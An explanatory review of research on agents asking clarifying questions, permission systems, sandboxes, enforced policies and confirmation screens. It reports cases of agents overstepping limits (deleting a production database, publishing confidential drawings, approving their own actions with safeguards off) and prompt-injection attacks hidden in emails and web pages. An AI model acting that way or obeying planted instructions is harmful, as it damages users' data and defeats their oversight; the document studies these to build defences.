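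*Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement for a coding assistant. A classifier first labels the user's prompt as clear or unclear, and only unclear prompts go to a model trained to write questions. Clear requests need little extra processing, but the classifier runs before any work begins, so it can't detect a gap that appears later, such as a second deployment that the agent finds only after logging in to the server.

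According to *CONTRA* (2026), Ask or Assume still misses many necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. CONTRA collects a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it had a higher F1 score than Ask or Assume with each of the four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands. CONTRA's developers ran these comparisons, so the results need independent confirmation.

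### Choosing the question

An agent can notice a gap and still ask a question too vague to fill it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure that mixed the two years. A model that Li and colleagues had trained asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019 and answered correctly.

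#### Uncertainty over the arguments of a tool call

The subscription example in the previous section treated every possible tool call as equally likely, but Suri and colleagues' formula also allows for calls with different probabilities. Each candidate call $c$ has a probability $\pi_c$, and the possible answers to a question $q$ divide the candidates into groups $C_1, C_2$ and so on. The value of the question is

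$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \sum_{m}\max_{c \in C_m}\pi_c \;-\; \max_{c}\pi_c$$

EVPI stands for "expected value of perfect information". The first term is the agent's chance of picking the right call after it hears the answer, and the second is its chance now.

Suppose a user says, "Send the report to Sam." She knows two people called Sam, and the folder contains a final version and a draft. The agent thinks the final version is four times as likely as the draft:

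| | Sam Okafor | Sam Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Draft | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent's best guess now has a 40% chance of being right. If it asks which Sam she means, it can send that person the final version and be right 80% of the time, so the question is worth $0.4 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.4$. If it asks which version she wants, it still has to guess the recipient and will be right 50% of the time, so that question is worth only $0.4 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and the agent should ask about Sam instead.

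In practice, the agent's probabilities are cruder than these. Suri and colleagues treat an argument that the model has filled in as certain, and assign equal probability to every possible value of an open argument. If both arguments were open here, all four calls would have a probability of 0.25 and the two questions would tie. The agent can learn from the tool's description which values are possible, but not which one the user is likely to want.

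The method still did well on ClarifyBench, a set of tasks that Suri and colleagues built around documents, travel, files, cars and share trading. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, an agent simply given a tool for asking questions made 42.9% of the tool calls correctly and asked 2.7 questions per task. With the new method, the agent made 59.7% correctly and asked 1.4 questions. Much of the gain in accuracy came from describing the tools' arguments in detail in the prompt, since an agent with such a prompt reached 55.7%. But that agent asked 2.6 questions per task, which suggests that the calculation's main benefit is fewer questions.

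Even with the calculation, the agent asked about one question per task when the request was already complete.

#### Questions the user can answer

A question can target the right gap and still fail if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller version of it write questions about 500 incomplete software issues. They counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't.

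Answerable questions were usually about something the user could see or do. Most people who report a bug can share the stack trace, a printout of what the program was doing when it failed, but few could explain the order in which the program's internal components run. It also helped to ask for a precise value, such as the Python version, or a short piece of code that reproduces the fault.

When the same researchers removed information from issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Losing error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, but this ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The ranking makes sense for debugging, where an error message often points to the faulty file, but it may not apply to an agent that books travel.

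Agents can also avoid unnecessary questions by first looking for the answers themselves. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they couldn't learn from it, which took roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away, some of them about details it could have found in the code. Haiku asked three questions from a fixed template, whatever the issue.

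### Training with rewards

Prompting does little to change a model's usual behaviour, so several teams have tried reinforcement learning. The model tries different responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is hard to design a score that rewards good questions without rewarding questions in general.

#### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, gives separate rewards for asking a useful question and for asking at the right time. It also rewards correct final answers.

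To score a question, a frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer $y^*$ is, once with the user's reply and once without it. If $h_t$ is the conversation so far and $u_t$ is the reply, the information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

For example, if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.33. A vague question that only makes the user repeat herself scores almost nothing.

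This reward can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no question to score. The other reward therefore uses human labels in the training data that mark whether each request is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request without asking earns no bonus, so the model can't increase its reward just by never asking.

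Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed. The last column scores how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones in conversations where it had asked a question:

| Rewards used | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.77 |
| Only the reward for timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| Only the reward for useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.73 |
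| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.66 |

Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 1,300 example conversations, but after that step alone it never asked questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the reward for timing led the model to ask questions and the reward for useful questions improved them.

The fully trained model still asked clarifying questions on about a quarter of the clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in the collection are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested it only on answering questions from tables, passages and general knowledge, where a needless question wastes a moment and a wrong answer changes nothing. They leave tool use for future work.

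#### Information gain for agents with tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar idea to agents that handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to work beside the agent and decide whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

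where $G^*$ is a written description of what the customer wants, $L$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), $x$ is the conversation so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and answer. Asking nothing earns zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than silence. The average reward had risen to about 0.15 after 200 steps of training, which means that a typical exchange made each token of the customer's true goal about 16% more probable.

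Across five different agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged good. With one agent, this cut success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%, so asking a question that reads well can be worse than asking none. These differences are less certain than they look, because there were only 50 airline tasks.

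The timing of the questions is a bigger concern. The clarifier asks them only after the agent has made a tool call and seen the result. This works when a search finds nothing, but it is too late if the call has deleted a file.

Suri and colleagues trained small models to decide whether to call a tool or ask a question first. They multiplied the reward for a correct tool call by the agent's certainty about it, and the reward for a question by its uncertainty. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, a test of whether to call a tool, ask, answer directly or decline. A model more than twice that size, trained without this weighting, reached 45.1%.

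#### Asking fewer, better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig used their findings about software issues to train a question writer called CLARITI. The obvious reward would be whether the coding agent then solves the issue, but that would mean running the whole agent for every set of questions tried in training. They scored the questions themselves instead, in four steps:

1. Does the issue already contain the answer?
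2. Is the question a generic one that would fit any issue?
3. Could the user answer it?
4. Does it concern the kind of information that most affects success?

A set of questions that fails one step gets no credit for later steps. Otherwise, CLARITI could have scored well on the third step by asking for facts the user had already given.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete issues without questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. It solved 41.6% when given the complete issues. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 was three issues, so the two helped about equally, but CLARITI asked fewer questions per issue (3.0 versus 5.1). On one issue, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't have answered.

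Even CLARITI often asked for things the user didn't have. The complete issue contained the answers to only about 37% of its questions.

### When more questions stop helping

The same study found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the share of questions that users could answer fell. Harder issues may prompt more questions, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that extra questions are useless. Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the question limit for the same tasks. The average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell.

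Both teams suspect that weak questions fill the conversation with material that distracts the agent. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig see support for this in CLARITI's results when they trained it without the third step. Success dropped to 24.4%, close to the 22.4% for no questions at all. Since it did not fall below 22.4%, this result shows that poor questions waste the user's time, but not that they harm the work.

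### Using the answer

In Ambig-SWE, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Haiku solved 26.8% of the issues and Sonnet 39.6%. Some of that gap exists because Sonnet is better at programming. Haiku used the answers well for its ability, since both models came about equally close to their own success rates on fully specified issues.

Qwen 3 Coder shows a different weakness. It sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer and then searched the code for them anyway, as if it were following a fixed routine. It solved 52% of the issues where it had been told the files and 55% of the others. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the answers clearly didn't help much. For Sonnet 3.5 the corresponding figures were 60% and 38%. (The models chose when to ask for this information, so the two groups of issues may differ in other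 ways.)

Stronger agents seem to benefit more from the same help. Deng and colleagues' clarifier raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 6.4 percentage points and GLM-4-32B's by 1.5, and GLM-4-32B is a much weaker agent on these tasks. Both this clarifier and CLARITI were used without training the agent that receives the answers. Deng and colleagues suggest training the clarifier and the agent together.

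Answers don't necessarily save work, either. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps per issue when it could ask questions and 65 when it couldn't.

### What the harness contributes

A model that writes a question in ordinary text may not wait for the reply. Li and colleagues found that some of their models wrote a question and then made up a plausible answer, while others restated the request without asking anything. A dedicated tool for asking the user prevents models from answering their own questions, because the question becomes a tool call and the harness doesn't resume the model until the user has responded.

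Giving a model a question tool doesn't teach it when to ask. On ClarifyBench, the GPT-4o agent that had only a question tool asked 2.2 questions per task even when the request was complete. Having a tool may still make a model more likely to ask. Ji and colleagues suspected this when a model asked more often in Codex than in OpenCode.

Harnesses can also make questions easier to answer. Claude Code's question tool, for instance, lets the model offer a short list of answers, so the user can choose one instead of typing. To write the list, the model has to work out what the user might mean, and it can't fall back on "Could you provide more context?" But the list contains only the possibilities the model has thought of, so the user also needs a way to type a different answer. For example, the model might list two people named Sam when the user wanted the report sent to a third.

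The software behind a tool can also request missing information from the user, which is called elicitation in the Model Context Protocol. If an agent calls a booking tool without a date, the server that runs the tool can send the harness a short message with a description of the missing field. The harness then shows the user a form, which she can fill in, decline or cancel. This doesn't depend on the model noticing the gap, because the server is programmed with the arguments it needs and the values it accepts.

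Elicitation works best when the model leaves an argument empty if the user hasn't supplied it. If the model invents a date, as the models in *Learning to Ask* tended to do, the server receives a complete request, with no obvious gap to trigger a question. The server also receives only the call, so it can't detect that the user meant a different Sam.

### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all the results above come from simulated users, which answer at once, have a settled goal, and have no other work to get back to. In Matsnev's tests, the agent received the complete original request as soon as it asked for clarification, so a vague question was as useful as a precise one. Deng and colleagues used a stricter simulated user, which during training revealed information only if the question was specific and relevant. Otherwise, the clarifier could have earned rewards with poor questions.

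The gaps are also mostly artificial. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real ones that people had written badly, and found that the real ones contained more error messages, links and unfinished sentences. They couldn't use the real ones in the test because no complete versions existed. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects coding sessions with real users, warns that good results on carefully written issues don't carry over to everyday use.

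*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) includes one of the few tests with real people. The researchers recruited 33 participants with programming experience and gave each one a task from SWE-bench Verified and one of three agents. The agents were GPT-5, Seed-OSS-36B (an open model), and PPP-36B, which had been trained to ask better questions.

Participants thought PPP-36B asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases. They often complained that the other two asked too few, so people don't necessarily resent questions when they want the work done properly. But some participants found PPP-36B's questions excessive or generic, and answering them took more effort than was assumed in training.

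With 33 people and three agents, each agent had only about 11 users. The participants were also working on other people's bugs, so they may have known less about the problem than someone who had run into it. When they couldn't supply a detail, PPP-36B sometimes repeated itself without making progress.

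## What can a user permit in advance?

An agent needs permission to act even when the user's request is clear. If it had to ask before each of 300 tool calls, and the user took a minute on average to notice and answer each prompt, the prompts would add five hours. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Users therefore grant some permissions before the work begins, so that they can do something else while the agent works.

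Users can't grant every permission in advance, because some needs appear only during the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent clearly needs only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. To permit this in advance, the user would have had to read the email herself or allow every tool that an email might require. Allowing every tool is dangerous, because one of the recent messages contains a stranger's instruction to forward the whole inbox.

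A user may also know which action she wants to permit but be unable to write a rule for it. Wang and colleagues point out that whether an agent can safely delete all the .tmp files in a folder depends on how the project uses them, which the file names don't show.

### What products offer

The 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed in April 2026 use three main kinds of safeguard. The table also lists two kinds that none of the systems offered, and the number of research papers on each.

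| Safeguard | What the user does | Systems | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Approves individual actions during the work | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent's behaviour | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | Marks how far the agent may trust each source of data | 0 | 8 |
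| Intent anchoring | Nothing, because a model compares each action with the original request | 0 | 5 |

A system counted as having a safeguard if it had at least one mechanism of that kind, so the figures measure how common each safeguard was, not how well it worked. Vendors have changed their products since April, so the figures, especially the zeros, may be out of date. Wang and colleagues think trust labelling has not become common because it requires people to reason in an unfamiliar way about where data came from.

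### Sandboxes and limits on reach

The operating system or container software enforces a sandbox's limits, so they don't depend on the model's input or output. If the sandbox has no network connection, a command that uploads files will fail no matter how the agent writes it. This makes sandboxes especially useful for agents with a shell.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files inside containers. Its browser is separate from the user's own and starts without her saved logins. She can list the websites that the agent may visit. If the agent needs another site, she sees the address, the page title and the agent's reason, and decides whether to allow it.

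Vendors have to choose how restrictive a sandbox is by default. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent that has no sandbox, with Codex, which runs in a container without network access. Aider's approach is convenient but prone to accidents, while Codex's is safer but hinders tasks that need the internet.

A sandbox can also fail because it is too large. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of the Replit customer's database to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. Even a small sandbox doesn't block harmful actions inside it, so an agent confined to one folder can still delete everything there.

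The software that enforces the boundary can have faults too. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, both since fixed, that affected users who opened an untrustworthy project. One could let the project's code run, and the other could send out the user's access keys, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Rashidi also reports a test in which researchers built known weaknesses into containers, and capable models found and exploited them.

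### Allow rules

An allow rule is a stored permission that lets matching tool calls run without a prompt. According to *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, users can limit a rule to certain modes. In the default mode, most tools that change something need confirmation. In the planning mode, the agent can only read. An editing mode approves some changes automatically, and a mode called "yolo" approves everything. A company's administrators can set rules that override employees' rules. However, Gemini CLI ignores the administrators' rules if their folder fails a security check, so a company could believe its limits are in force when they aren't.

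The harness compares a rule with the text of a call, which may not show what the call does. Suppose a programmer allows any command that begins with "python" so that an agent can run her tests without asking. Python is a general-purpose language, so her rule allows nearly anything her account can do, including deleting a folder or sending a password file to a website with a single line of code.

A user could allow only the command that runs one particular test file. This narrow permission helps only if the agent can't edit that file, because otherwise the agent could put any code there before running it.

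Permissions also widen over time, because a rule that a user creates by clicking "always allow" outlasts the task she had in mind. Wang and colleagues found no systematic way in which products later take such rights back, so the agent's scope only grows. A programmer who allowed uploads to a shared server during an urgent repair in March may have forgotten about it by June, when the agent is working on something else. (A later section reports how many users set broad rules.)

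Limiting a permission to the situation in which the user gave it would reduce this problem. Gemini CLI takes the current mode into account when it applies stored approvals, to keep its planning mode safe. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is finished.

### Written instructions

Users can also write limits in plain language, in files such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or .cursorrules for Cursor. The harness passes this text to the model but doesn't enforce it, so the limits hold only if the model follows them.

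These instructions can express limits that would be hard to turn into a rule. For example, a model can follow "Don't rename any page that a client has linked to" by searching old emails for links, but a harness that matches file names can't apply it. Stating the limits can also make an agent less likely to exceed them, as the tests of overeager agents showed.

But text planted by an attacker may override an instruction, so limits that guard against serious harm need enforcement outside the model as well.

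### Policies that the harness enforces

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, uses formal rules. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In the example with Alice's email, one rule lets the agent post to Slack only if the recipient is the user's own account.

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, first those that forbid calls and then those that allow them. It blocks the call if no rule applies. The agent is normally told why a call was blocked, so that it can try another way. Whoever writes a rule can choose to stop the agent or consult the user instead. No model takes part in the check, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

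Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms deals with mistakes in the policy itself. None of the papers on access control deals with overeager actions, although a well-chosen policy could block many such actions.

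### Policies written for one task

A policy that never changes will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. Deleting emails is reasonable when the user wants to clear out her inbox, but not when she wants a summary of it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request and ordinary code checks the agent's actions against it.

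The model that writes the policy receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer considers trustworthy. In the prototype, the trusted information included email addresses and folder names but not the contents of emails. An attacker therefore can't change the policy by sending the user a message.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The resulting policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Each rule comes with a short explanation that a person can check.

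This policy shows how hard such a check can be. It would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down". It would also accept a stranger's domain that begins with "work.com", because the printed pattern matches any address containing "@work.com". Someone who read only the explanations would probably miss both problems.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee.

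| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out any request in her urgent emails.

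With this protection, the agent failed two of the 14 tasks that it could otherwise complete. Conseca sometimes blocked a step that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent didn't find another way. The experiment was small and used invented tasks and a model that is now old, so the share of tasks lost could be quite different in a current product.

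Conseca can't set rules for steps that depend on text withheld from it. If a user asks an agent to do what her manager's email says, Conseca has to write the policy without the email's contents. It also checks each action separately, so a rule that lets the agent send one harmless email would also let it send thousands.

#### Letting the policy change

Progent also starts with a policy that a model writes from the user's request, but the policy can change during the work. After a tool call, the model may propose a new version. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy allows and $A(P')$ is the set that the new one would allow, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

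$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

To take effect without approval, a new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A program called a solver checks this mathematically. A new policy that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval.

In the example with Alice's email, permission to use Slack is an addition, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack account, Progent can restrict messages to that account without anyone's approval. If the stranger's message then leads the model to add permission to forward the inbox, someone has to approve that addition too.

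Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, chat and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the other collection, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents did the legitimate tasks about as well as before.

In these runs, Progent approved every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection therefore came from the first policy. With no later changes, that policy reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer reduced them to zero, but the test assumed the reviewer understood the risks and would refuse suspicious additions.

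Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that a user would see few prompts. The figure might be higher elsewhere, because Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that *Progent*'s guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead to looser policies. The approval step addresses the second objection only if whoever approves additions reads them.

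These tests also measured attacks, not misunderstandings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows too much. If a user asks an agent to "delete the old deployment", the model that writes the policy has to guess which deployment is old, as does the agent. If both pick the same wrong one, the policy will allow the agent to delete it.

Developers could write policies before anyone uses an application. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, which helps developers write policies for different situations while they build the application. They can then review and correct these policies, and the harness doesn't have to generate new ones during a task. This suits an application with a known set of functions better than a shell, where developers can't anticipate everything a user might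 want.

### Approving a plan

A user can approve a description of the work instead of rules. Magentic-UI first asks a question if the request seems unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. If it later needs a different plan, she has to accept that one too.

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of buying a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. The request is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask, but the user can correct the plan before the agent wastes any work.

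An accepted plan is a weaker limit than it may appear, because the harness ensures that the user has accepted it but a model decides what each step involves. Mozannar and colleagues often found that agents did more than a step's description implied. Plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four task collections they used, so a user may approve two sentences that lead to dozens of clicks.

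#### Guards on risky actions

For this reason, Magentic-UI also checks individual actions. Its developers put every type of action into one of three groups:

- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling: the agent goes ahead.
- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the user has to approve it.
- **Possibly irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask the user.

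The last group is the hardest to handle because a button marked "Continue" might open another page or place an order, so the user again depends on the model's judgement.

In a test of the safeguards with their normal settings, none of 24 attacks succeeded. The attacks included fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. When the researchers turned the safeguards off, they could get the agent to give away private keys, and to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. Anyone designing an approval step therefore has to make sure the agent can't complete it. In Biometric Update, Vuppala recommends requiring something an agent can't supply, such as a passkey or a biometric check, for risky requests.

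#### What planning together adds

In an hour-long study with 12 people, participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Three complained that the agent had not taken their changes into account. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, although several wanted to approve payments. The participants were new to the system, so the study says more about first impressions than about how carefully people would read plans after a month. (A later section covers how often users reject them.)

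Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task. The success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, so planning does not account for all of the improvement.

Planning may also give an agent some protection from attacks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, with hostile instructions hidden in the material the models read. Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when agents chose one step at a time and 79.05% when they planned first. Planning seemed to help agents notice instructions that didn't belong to the task, though it also made them less able to deal with surprises. Because most attacks still succeeded, planning can't replace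 limits that the harness enforces.

### Credentials for one job

The service an agent connects to can also limit what it does through the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital tokens that give it access). The read-only mail rights described earlier are one example.

Vuppala gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her permission to view a dashboard of customer data. If two dashboards match, the assistant asks which one she means. It then shows her the exact request, and she confirms it. The system records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the single action she approved, submitting one request for viewing access. The approval works once and expires if the agent doesn't use it.

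If Emily then asks the assistant to grant the access directly, it may try, as Vuppala's test agent did. But the application blocks the change because the assistant's credentials don't allow it to change anyone's access. Emily approved only a request for access, and someone with authority over the dashboard still has to agree to it.

OAuth is a common standard for letting one application act for a user in another, and two of its extensions support this arrangement. With Token Exchange, the agent acts on Emily's behalf under its own identity, and the service can record both names. With Rich Authorization Requests, the token can limit the agent to one action on one object, such as viewing a single dashboard.

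Vuppala notes that neither standard determines what Emily is entitled to delegate. Her employer has to decide that, and the service has to enforce the decision. Narrow credentials also do little to limit an agent that can find broader ones, such as an administrator's password in an old file. If the narrow credentials expire too soon, a long job stops until someone renews them.

### Tidying a folder and publishing a site

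Suppose that Ruth asks her assistant to "tidy the project folder and publish the site". The folder, called site, contains drafts, old images and a subfolder called public, which holds everything that visitors to her firm's website can see. With some help, she sets these permissions:

| Tool | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Allowed inside the site folder |
| Move a file | Allowed inside the site folder, but never over an existing file |
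| Delete a file | Forbidden |
| Publish | Allowed once before 6 pm, from the public subfolder to the firm's own web address |
| Anything else, including the shell | Blocked |

The assistant runs in a sandbox that contains only the site folder, and its credentials for the web host let it publish but not change the account.

While tidying, the assistant notices that the site contains copies of photographs from the firm's building projects. It tries to save space by deleting the originals, which are in another folder. The harness blocks the call because of the rule against deletion, which applies even if Ruth didn't think of the photographs in advance. The sandbox would also have prevented the deletion.

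The assistant also finds drawings of a building that a client hasn't announced yet. They are in the drafts folder, but it decides that they belong with the other images, moves them to the public subfolder, and then publishes the site. The rules permit both actions, but together they put the client's confidential drawings on the web. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this weakness, in which each action passes its own check but the sequence does harm.

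Ruth could forbid moving anything into the public subfolder. That would protect the drawings, but the assistant could no longer put a finished page there, which may be part of what she wanted. She could also let it tidy freely but withhold permission to publish until she has seen which files would become public. This would interrupt her work once, but she would have a list to check.

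## What should a confirmation show, and when is undo better?

Ruth wants to see which files will become public before her assistant publishes the site. Companies that build agents and businesses that use them ask for this kind of check before much the same actions: purchases, messages to other people, deletions, and changes to who has access. Most of these affect third parties or are hard to reverse.

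OpenAI drew up such a list for Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that used a web browser on its user's behalf. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. It refused some tasks, such as trading shares. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, users took over the browser to enter passwords and payment details.

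Which actions should need confirmation depends on the setting. A shop that sends hundreds of routine delivery notices a day has little reason to approve each one. OpenAI lets developers using GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, write their own confirmation policies to suit the risk they are willing to take.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI first tested Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which could have been corrected within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, removed labels from mail in bulk (twice), set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. A list of risky actions could easily leave out the reminder, because setting one looks harmless.

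With safeguards, Operator's model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, averaged over 607 tasks. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the 92% applied to those mistakes too, users would have had to catch about 98% of the ones Operator showed them for a 90% reduction ($0.90/0.92 \approx 0.98$). Expecting users to catch that many is optimistic, as the next section explains.

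Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a similar overall confirmation rate for Operator's successor, 91.0%, which the company considered an underestimate. The agent did better where mistakes would be worst, asking every time before financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. At a rate of 91%, an agent that takes 20 actions a week requiring confirmation would take about two of them without asking.

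These figures count only the times an agent failed to ask, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI now also tests for asking too often. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among its tests for deceptive behaviour, because an earlier model had done it.

More recent system cards also look at whether models avoid causing damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on confirmations during computer use and on avoiding accidental destruction of data. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, which would leave users fewer such mistakes to catch.

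### Listing the details and getting a yes

A model that has learned to ask for confirmation may still fail to do so. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra published in 2024, requires an online shop's agent to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges an order. Developers usually put this rule in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it.

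In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the confirmation rule into code. The agent's first call to a tool that changes an order is only a dry run. The code checks the arguments and whether the shop allows the change, then supplies a confirmation message for the agent to pass on to the customer. The order changes only after the customer agrees.

The dry run also lets the agent tell the customer about consequences they couldn't have known about. In this shop, nobody can change an order's delivery address after changing its items, so when the agent asks the customer to confirm new items, it also asks whether the address needs to change.

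With this and other improvements, such as a better product search, an agent running GPT-4o completed 82.6% of the shop's tasks, up from 68.3%. But the model still determines whether the customer's reply counts as a yes. If a customer writes "yes, if it arrives by Friday" and the model passes this to the code as a plain yes, the code will accept it.

### Commands and effects

The permission prompts of coding agents often show a command, which can be harder for a user to check than a customer's list of items and prices. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their file access, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of these reports, part of the problem was a prompt that didn't make clear what users were approving.

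In one example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The confirmation prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches the result. A prompt showing the change itself, one word in one file, would have been far easier to check. Short commands such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as hard to judge, because the prompt doesn't show what setup.py contains.

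Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends that an approval screen show the system and recipient, the exact change, the records affected, the money or data at stake, and the consequences. It should also let the user refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. For two of Ruth's requests, a confirmation might contain the following:

| Detail | Deleting old drawings | Ordering plotter paper |
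|---|---|---|
| Target | 14 files in the folder "Mill Lane" | The firm's account with its usual supplier |
| Current state | The client has 12 of them, and two changed yesterday | An order for the same paper is already on its way |
| Exact change | Delete all 14 | Buy another 40 rolls |
| Recipient | Nobody outside the firm | The supplier, who will deliver to the firm's old address |
| Cost | No charge | £620 |
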